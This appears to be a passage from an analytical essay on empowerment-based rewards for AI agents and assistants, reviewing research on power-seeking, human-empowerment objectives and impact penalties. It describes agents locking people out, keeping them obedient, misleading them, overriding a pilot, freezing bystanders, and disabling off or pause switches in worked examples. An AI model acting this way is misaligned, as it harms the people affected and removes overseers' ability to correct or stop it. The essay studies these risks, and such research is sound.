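In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer shows a robot a card at each step, and the robot can write in a notebook. The robot gets the most reward by writing random symbols, because anyone who reads the notebook later can work out exactly what it did. This fills the notebook with information but gives the robot no advantage over anyone.

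### What the agent actually learns

Even an accurate reward for reaching empowered states might not give an agent the goal of control. Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues built controllers that calculated empowerment before every action. Given a correct model of a new environment, these controllers would still choose the action with the highest estimated empowerment. A trained policy can instead turn observations directly into actions, so it may consist of habits that happened to raise empowerment during training.

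Thorstad describes a similar case of goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Training on empowerment could produce the same habit, because a key raises empowerment wherever there are locked doors. Researchers could test for this by moving a trained agent to a world where keys open nothing. If it kept collecting them, it would appear to be hoarding resources, but the keys would give it no extra control.

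Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as agents become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He finds this reassuring because these agents should learn goals closer to the ones their designers intended. But when the designers reward control, better generalization is worrying, because an agent that learned the intended goal perfectly would seek control in every new situation.

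Such an agent might also lack Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank. Training on empowerment alone gives an agent no reward for fairness or other people's welfare, so any such restraint would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training or limits on what the agent can do.

### Empowerment as a bonus

Designers may add empowerment to an agent's task reward to help the agent explore. Suppose they give an agent a reward of 1 for each step in room X, plus a bonus of 0.6 for each bit of empowerment in the state it enters. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent at Hub can go to room X and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. If it stays at Hub, it collects a bonus of 1.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 12. The best policy is therefore to stay at Hub and never do the task. Any bonus above 0.5 per bit has this effect.

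van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, used a bonus at every step to train agents to cooperate. A speaker knew which landmark was the target, and a listener had to go there by following the speaker's messages. The bonus was transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from one agent's action to its partner's next action. It is high when the partner would react reliably to whatever the agent did. The researchers report that it improved performance in three simulated tasks.

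They argue that this bonus does not interfere with finding the best policy, because capacity measures the influence an agent could have. An agent can therefore earn the bonus without varying its actions. This is true in any given state, but a bonus that is higher in some states than in others can still change where the agent goes. It does so at Hub, where the agent earns 1.2 per step while always taking the same action.

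In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that avoids this problem, known as potential-based reward shaping. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the bonus is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and the potential $\Phi$ is a function that gives every state a number. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the main theorem: a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. We can see why by adding up the discounted bonuses along any path that continues forever:

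$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel as long as $\Phi$ is bounded. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so no policy can change it.

In the example, let the potential be 0.6 times a state's one-step empowerment, which makes it 1.2 at Hub, 0.6 at Start and 0 in room X. The agent earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.48 for moving from Start to Hub, which may help it learn to go there. If it stays at Hub, it loses 0.12 at every step, which totals 1.2 after discounting. If it goes to room X, it loses 1.2 at once and nothing afterwards. Since the total loss is the same either way, the agent chooses by task reward alone and goes to room X.

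Without a task reward, all policies would be equally good, so this form of bonus removes the incentive to seek control for its own sake. If the agent still seeks control, it does so because control helps with the task, which is the instrumental power-seeking that the theorems describe.

Learned estimates of empowerment may depend on more than the current state, which the original theorem did not allow. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to cover many such rewards. They report that their method stopped agents from settling on worse policies in two simple test environments and could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers ways to convert any bonus into a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

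The other complication is that many tasks end after a limited number of steps. Nothing then cancels the potential of the final state, so the agent may gain from finishing in a state with high empowerment. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the conversion methods deal with this by subtracting all the accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step. The guarantee still covers only optimal policies, so an agent that stops learning before it reaches one may keep some of the habits that the bonus encouraged.

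### When the agent would disempower others

Salge and colleagues' block-building agents reduced the empowerment of other types of agent only as a side effect. An agent may also have a direct reason to interfere with others, because their unpredictable actions add noise to the channel between its actions and what it later senses.

Suppose a robot uses a switch to send a cart to one of two rooms, and a person sometimes reverses the switch without the robot knowing. If the person never does this, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment over the cart. If the person does it 10% of the time, the robot has about 0.53 bits, and if they do it half the time, it has none. But if the person always reverses the switch, the opposition is predictable and doesn't reduce the robot's empowerment. The robot has 1 bit again, because it can use the opposite setting to send the cart to either room.

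When the person reverses the switch 10% of the time, the robot could almost double its empowerment by locking them out. A risk that someone will switch the robot off at an unpredictable moment, like the 2% risk at Hub, would give it a similar reason to lock that person out. The robot might also have milder options, such as moving to a cart that nobody else uses. If its sensors do not record where the cart goes, what the person does with the switch does not affect its empowerment.

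Other people can also increase the robot's empowerment. Someone who reliably fetches whichever of eight objects the robot requests could add up to 3 bits. The robot would then have a reason to keep this person nearby and obedient, which might leave them less free than being locked out. Belikov notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high if other agents behave in regular or submissive ways. Agents might divide up a territory, with each keeping its own toy. One agent might also refuse to answer another's messages to save energy, which would lower the other's empowerment.

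*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* provides a way to calculate these effects when agents move continuously. In the simplest case, an agent controlling a single quantity has an empowerment of

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N + Q}\right)$$

where $P$ is the strength of its own effect, $N$ is the sensor noise and $Q$ is the disturbance from other agents. If $P$ is 15 and $N$ is 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. A neighbour that adds a disturbance of 4 reduces this to 1 bit. Each agent's best way of using its own actions depends on what the others do, so the method updates the agents in turn until none can raise its empowerment by changing alone.

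The paper applies this method to a pair of pendulums joined by a tendon. A dominance hierarchy developed when one agent was stronger than the other, but the agents cooperated when their strengths were similar. Both agents had the same kind of objective in each case, so the objective alone did not determine whether one would dominate. In these experiments, agents treat each other's actions as noise, and each chooses its next action as if the others will do nothing. Agents that could predict each other or make agreements might behave differently.

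Earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and colleagues produced similarly varied results. According to Salge and colleagues, in some situations one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, while in others selfish agents all end up with high empowerment. In still others, the agents settle into a balance like a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

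An agent can disempower someone as a goal or as a side effect. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes hostile characters for a dungeon game, created by extending an earlier method for companion characters with a policy that minimizes the player's empowerment. The characters adapted their hostile behaviour when the researchers changed the level or the rules. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment does not have the goal of disempowering others, and will hinder them only when this increases or protects its own control.

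A single harmful action also doesn't show whether someone is worse off overall. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that help one person while a bystander is present. It calculates the bystander's total loss as the loss from harmful trade-offs minus any gains from the assistant's other behaviour. The same calculation would apply to an agent that serves only itself.

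Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking POWER disempowers others. For empowerment, the formula gives at least part of the answer, because it includes the noise that other agents create. An agent has a reason to restrict people when their actions make the outcomes it measures less predictable and it has no easier way to gain as much control. We can't tell from the formula how often real environments would meet these conditions.

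### Would an ideal reward maximizer also maximize empowerment?

So far we have treated agents rewarded for empowerment as different from agents rewarded for a task. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that the most capable task-driven agents would maximize empowerment too. If they are right, seeking control for its own sake would be part of ideal intelligence and not just the result of a particular reward.

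Their argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives each one a weight based on its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computation. Self-AIXI, a later version, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the agent's prediction of its own actions, $\zeta$. Their central equation is

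$$\mathcal{E}_\phi = \max_{q_\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\right] + \mathcal{I}(Z;H)$$

The left-hand side is "variational empowerment", the kind of estimate a decoder provides. The first term on the right is minus the gap between $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$ over $k$ steps, and $\mathcal{I}(Z;H)$ is the empowerment from the agent's actions $Z$ to what follows, $H$. Hayashi and Takahashi treat $\zeta$ as the decoder $q_\phi$. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the gap shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. They conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment.

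The equation shows a bound becoming tight. The gap measures how inaccurate the estimate is, and closing it makes the estimate equal to $\mathcal{I}(Z;H)$. But improving $\zeta$ cannot increase $\mathcal{I}(Z;H)$ itself, because $\zeta$ does not appear in it.

Closing the gap doesn't make an agent prefer states with more control, as the hub example shows. Suppose an agent gets a reward only in Off, has learned the optimal policy and predicts its own actions perfectly. The gap is then zero, which is Hayashi and Takahashi's condition for maximum variational empowerment. Yet the agent goes to Off, where its empowerment is 0 bits forever.

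Treating a policy as a decoder is also a problem, because a policy gives the probability of an action before its outcome is known, while a decoder gives the probability afterwards. If an agent at Hub chooses among its four moves at random, its policy gives each move a probability of 1/4. Once we see the agent in room X, a correct decoder gives the move to X a probability of 1. Mutual information depends on the difference between these two probabilities. Hayashi and Takahashi set the correct decoder equal to the optimal policy's action probabilities. For an agent that follows this policy, the two probabilities are then the same at a horizon of one step, and the mutual information is zero in every state. In a deterministic environment, it is zero at every horizon.

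Their definition of $H$ also has a problem, because the history it refers to includes the agent's past actions. Taken literally, $H$ always reveals what the agent did, so every state has the maximum empowerment, as in the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". We can avoid this by reading $H$ as the state that results from the actions, but it still doesn't follow that a more accurate estimate means greater control.

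Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that their added penalty does not change which policy is optimal, and that Self-AIXI's performance eventually matches AIXI's. AIXI maximizes reward, so if it seeks control, the equations give us no reason to think it does so for anything other than reward.

They also give an informal argument about two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. They suggest that an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent between them, while an agent seeking empowerment would choose the one with more control. This is correct for an agent that has an empowerment reward, but it doesn't show that AIXI has one. A reward maximizer that looks far enough ahead might also choose the region with more control, because control could bring more reward later.

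Kiefer also describes empowerment maximization as a form of variational inference, a method of approximating probabilities that are hard to calculate. This description can reveal mathematical similarities between theories, but we would still need to show that an agent's actions lead it to more empowered states before concluding that it seeks control. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

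### An experiment that would separate the agents

None of the experiments by Mohamed and Rezende, Massari and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, or Song and colleagues compared agents trained on empowerment, on POWER and on random rewards in the same environment. Ji and colleagues compared an agent trained on empowerment with one rewarded for survival, but a single alternative goal can't show what most goals would lead to.

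The small examples lead to clear predictions for such an experiment. The predictions in the table are for optimal agents, with independent uniform rewards for the random group and, in the hub example, a discount rate close to 1.

| Reward | At Start | At Hub | Switch or 80% accurate dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Always goes to Hub | Always stays | Always takes the switch |
| POWER | Always goes to Hub | Always stays | Always takes the dial |
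| Random | 80% go to Hub | 75% leave for a room | 54% take the dial |

The hub example distinguishes agents that value control for its own sake from most agents that use it for something else. The choice between the switch and the dial also distinguishes empowerment from POWER, which the hub example can't do. The switch and dial choice shows how weak a general tendency may be, since only 54% of agents with random rewards would take the device with more POWER.

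Trained agents might not match these predictions, because their estimates could be wrong or they might have learned only habits, so they would need to be tested in environments that differ from the ones they trained in. To find out whether the agents disempower others, researchers could add a person or another agent who sometimes interferes, and vary how predictable the interference is. An agent that seeks empowerment should put more effort into blocking unpredictable interference than predictable interference.

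## What changes if an agent maximizes human empowerment?

An obedient robot can add to a person's empowerment by fetching whatever the person requests, just as an obedient person can for a robot. Several researchers have therefore proposed rewarding an AI system for people's empowerment instead of its own. The system's reward then depends on how many objects the person could get by asking, so it doesn't have to work out which one the person wants.

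The definition hardly changes. The person's actions $A_h$ become the input of the channel, and the assistant's policy $\pi_r$ becomes part of the environment that connects them to an outcome:

$$\mathcal{E}_h(s \mid \pi_r) = \max_{p(a_h)} I(A_h; S' \mid s, \pi_r)$$

Training an agent can raise a person's empowerment in a given state, though not the agent's own, because a more responsive assistant makes the person's actions have more effect on what happens.

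Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani discussed this proposal for a single person in 2017. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested it with real users, who controlled a simulated machine with an assistant's help. Calculating channel capacity was too slow for this, so they used a faster proxy. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe this proxy as the spread of the final states that random actions lead to. Such a proxy can count noise as control, as it would for the drone in a storm.

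*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead used effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. The assistant tries to keep the likely results of the person's possible actions very different from one another, both now and later.

### Coding assistants

These early assistants worked in small grid worlds and simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When programmers write routine code, the next few words are easy to predict, so typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. An assistant should write this part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

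The Empower method needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The first four have a combined probability of 0.81, and the fifth lowers it to 0.41, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first four.

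Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on solutions that the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote for 4,138 programming-contest questions. The same model then played the programmer on 554 new problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the strongest alternative.

They also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used two assistants for 15 minutes each:

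| | Empower | Untrained model, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also tended to rate Empower's suggestions as more relevant (61%), but this difference was not significant.

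It is less clear that empowerment explains the result. The assistant in the study made fewer and shorter suggestions than its rival, and people may have liked being interrupted less. The simulated tests partly address this, because Empower also beat assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length. But the method measures how predictable text is, which gives only an upper limit on the programmer's influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The study supports training an assistant to stop when it is unsure, at least for contest problems, but it doesn't test what an assistant would do if it planned ahead to increase someone's empowerment.

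### Options that people would rather use

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that if power helps with nearly every final goal, an AI that gives people power doesn't need a detailed model of their values. Cannell also argues that, for a wide class of values, the plans that maximize an agent's power converge with the plans that maximize its true values as the agent becomes more patient.

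The hub example contradicts this claim as a general rule, because even very patient agents with random rewards usually leave Hub for a room, while an agent that maximizes empowerment never does. Suppose a person at Hub wants to live in room X, and an assistant is maximizing that person's empowerment. The assistant gains nothing by locking the rooms, since the person would then have only one option, and so 0 bits of empowerment. It does best if the doors stay open and the person never goes through them, so it has a reason to talk the person out of moving.

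Several replies to the essay make similar objections. Charlie Steiner argues that an AI that wants him to have power would oppose his exercising it, because he might use it up. The AI would rather persuade or rewrite him to want power for its own sake, whatever he valued before. Another commenter gives examples of people who want to commit themselves to something even though it leaves them with fewer options, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

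The same commenter points to an experiment by Du and colleagues in which people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot. The copilot's reward combined the original task reward with the pilot's empowerment. It could help people land, but it tended to override the pilot and hover when empowerment had too much weight. Cannell replies that the game is too short, and that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing. That answers the spacecraft case well, but looking further ahead doesn't help the person who wants to settle in room X.

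Cannell also describes grid-world experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant maximized the number of states another agent could reach. When the assistant didn't plan far enough ahead, it blocked a tunnel that led to a large reward, because the other agent would have had fewer options inside. With a longer planning horizon, it moved aside and let the other agent collect the reward.

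Cannell accepts that empowerment represents only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title includes "almost", and suggests learning people's short-term values separately. But an assistant also needs to know something about people's values to help with long-term decisions. Choosing a home or a career closes off alternatives, and the assistant can't tell when someone is ready to choose without knowing something about what they value.

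### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Another commenter imagines a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but couldn't use it to get anything they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can happen. Suppose a person wants to open one of four doors. A panel with one button for each door gives 2 bits of empowerment. A dial that opens no doors but sets a light to any of 1,000 colours gives almost 10 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer the dial instead of the panel.

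If someone rewires the panel so that every button opens the wrong door, the person still has 2 bits of empowerment, but will never get the right door if they keep trusting the labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a high enough ability to attain goals guarantees some empowerment, but that no amount of empowerment guarantees that a person can attain any goal. In simulations of random environments, the measures they compared agreed on the best state about half the time.

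Heitzig and Potham therefore replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person can attain. For each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that the person would attain it if they tried, given their own mistakes and what everyone else is likely to do. The person's power is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with empowerment. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliable control, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If each final state of the switch and the dial compared earlier is a possible goal, then with $\zeta = 2$ the switch gives 1 bit and the 80% accurate dial gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.64)$, about 1.36 bits. The dial therefore scores higher than the switch on this measure, as it does on POWER, but lower on empowerment.

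It also accounts for people being overwhelmed by choice. Suppose a person faces a menu in which every option fulfils a different goal, and they are 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With $\zeta = 2$, the two measures give:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-based power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bit |
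| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot maximizing goal-based power would offer six options, while one maximizing empowerment would offer as many as it could.

Heitzig and Potham tested a learning robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. This shows the method can work, but not that counting goals was necessary. Unlocking the door also increases the number of cells the person can reach, so a reward based on channel capacity would have favored it too.

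Counting goals still gives a higher score to keeping options open, even when people would rather use them. A person at Hub can attain any of four goals and has about 2 bits. Once they move to room X, they have attained one goal and can attain no others, so they have $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The measure gives an attained goal no more weight than one the person could attain with certainty.

### Effects on bystanders

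An assistant that empowers one person may disempower another. The experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* put an assistant, a user and a bystander in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere whenever they reached it. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximize the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment over time was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

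The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, out of 100 generated for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing user empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

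The assistant never aimed to harm the bystander, but in one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did not help the user.

The choice of objective made a clear difference only for the two more capable assistants. The researchers hypothesize that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference, and that the other assistant had less reason to do so because its estimates already assumed the bystander would move at random. The rates may not carry over to ordinary settings, because the layout generator deliberately started the user in confined places with boxes nearby.

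The researchers also rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also led the user to reach fewer goals and the bystander to reach more.

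### Sharing power between people and over time

A simple sum lets an assistant take a bit from a person who has almost none, as long as someone else gains more than a bit. Heitzig and Potham want to prevent this. If $X_h$ is a person's effective number of attainable goals, so that $W_h = \log_2 X_h$, their robot receives the reward

$$U_r = -\left(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Setting $\eta$ above 1 also discourages the robot from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another.

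Suppose $\xi = 1$ and two people can each choose between two goals. The sum in the formula is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains. The robot will therefore never take away one person's choice to give the other more power.

But the protection fails in a larger group. With three such people, the sum starts at 1.5. If one loses their choice while the other two each gain enough to choose among five goals, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which the robot prefers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general condition that $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$ to protect one person's last choice between two goals from gains to $k$ others who start with the same choice. With a million others, $\xi$ must be at least about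 20.

The 2026 paper derives most of these formulas from axioms. For example, adding a goal that a person can't reach should leave their power unchanged, and delaying all of a person's goals equally should not change which situations give them more power. Together with a few similar requirements, these imply that individual power has the form above, with $\zeta$ greater than 1. Readers may disagree about the axioms, but if they dislike a result, they can see which axiom to reject. The paper also adds a parameter for aversion to uncertainty about people's future power.

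The paper contains no experiments, but it proves several results about simple situations. In one, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot can ask for confirmation before it acts. If the person discounts each step of delay by 1%, the discounted probability of getting what they want is 0.891 when the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 when it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 when it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once. A robot maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because a mistaken order has as much influence as a correct one.

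In another result, the robot can commit in advance to how it will respond to people's actions. It generally does so, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave.

### Power as a means to empowering people

Rewarding an agent for human empowerment removes its terminal reason to seek power but leaves the instrumental one. Cannell argues that an altruistic AI would also begin by empowering itself, because it could help people more once it had more knowledge and resources. Its early plans would therefore look much like those of a selfish AI, and Cannell acknowledges that people might be unable to tell the two AIs apart by their actions or words.

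Heitzig and Potham expect something similar to happen by accident. A robot that does research and shares all its findings may gain more power than the people it informs, because only the robot understands some of the findings. They also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. They note that these effects would occur only when total human power increased as a result, and leave open whether the effects are undesirable. But the robot would use its own model of people to judge whether total human power would increase, and that model could be wrong.

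The clearest conflict is over switching the assistant off. Suppose an assistant maximizes the discounted total of a person's empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.99. The person can reach eight outcomes at each step with its help (3 bits) and only two without it (1 bit). A working off switch adds a ninth outcome, which raises the person's empowerment to 3.17 bits, but if the person uses the switch, their empowerment drops to 1 bit per step from then on. The assistant therefore achieves a higher total by disabling the switch if it expects the person to press it more than about once in 1,200 steps.

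Heitzig and Potham prove a similar result for their own objective. For most parameter values, their robot disables a button that would destroy it but leaves a pause button working. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use the buttons too often, or if enough of their power comes from its help, so a more useful robot has a stronger reason to resist being paused.

They suggest making the robot assume there is always a small chance that it will start acting at random or even minimizing people's power. The robot would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it. They haven't tested this either.

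Ellis and colleagues write that training an assistant to empower itself "would create a general power-seeking agent", but that their own work does not pose this risk. Their second claim is reasonable for a model that learns to finish predictable lines of code, since it doesn't plan to acquire anything, but it doesn't extend to an agent that plans far ahead to increase human power.

### Penalizing changes in the agent's own ability

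Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, approaches the problem from the other side. The agent has an ordinary task, and its designers penalize it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. With $N$ auxiliary reward functions, a simple version of the reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

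$R$ is the task reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty counts losses of ability as well as gains, so the agent has a reason to avoid both collecting power and destroying options.

Unlike an agent that maximizes human empowerment, this one has a reason not to block its off switch. Suppose someone presses a switch that will move the agent from Hub to Off unless it intervenes. The agent has a discount rate of 0.9 and five auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step in a different final place. If it does nothing, it can get 9 from the goal for Off and nothing from the others. If it blocks the switch and stays at Hub, it can get 9 from the goal for Hub and 8.1 from the goal for each room, but nothing from the goal for Off.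 The average absolute change is 8.46, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty for staying on is 8.46.

But as Heitzig and Potham point out, the penalty measures only what the agent can do, not what people can do. An agent could freeze a bystander without penalty if this did not affect its ability to achieve its own auxiliary goals. It might also be penalized for unlocking a door that a person needs, because it could then go through the door too.

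Designers could combine the two approaches by rewarding an assistant for human power and penalizing it for increases in its own. They would still have to decide how much help to give up for a less powerful assistant, since a robot often has to gain some ability, for example by picking up a key, before it can help anyone. Heitzig and Potham mention another possibility, in which an AI system pursues a separate task but must never let long-term human power fall. They warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, which would happen if every available action, including doing nothing, reduced human power.
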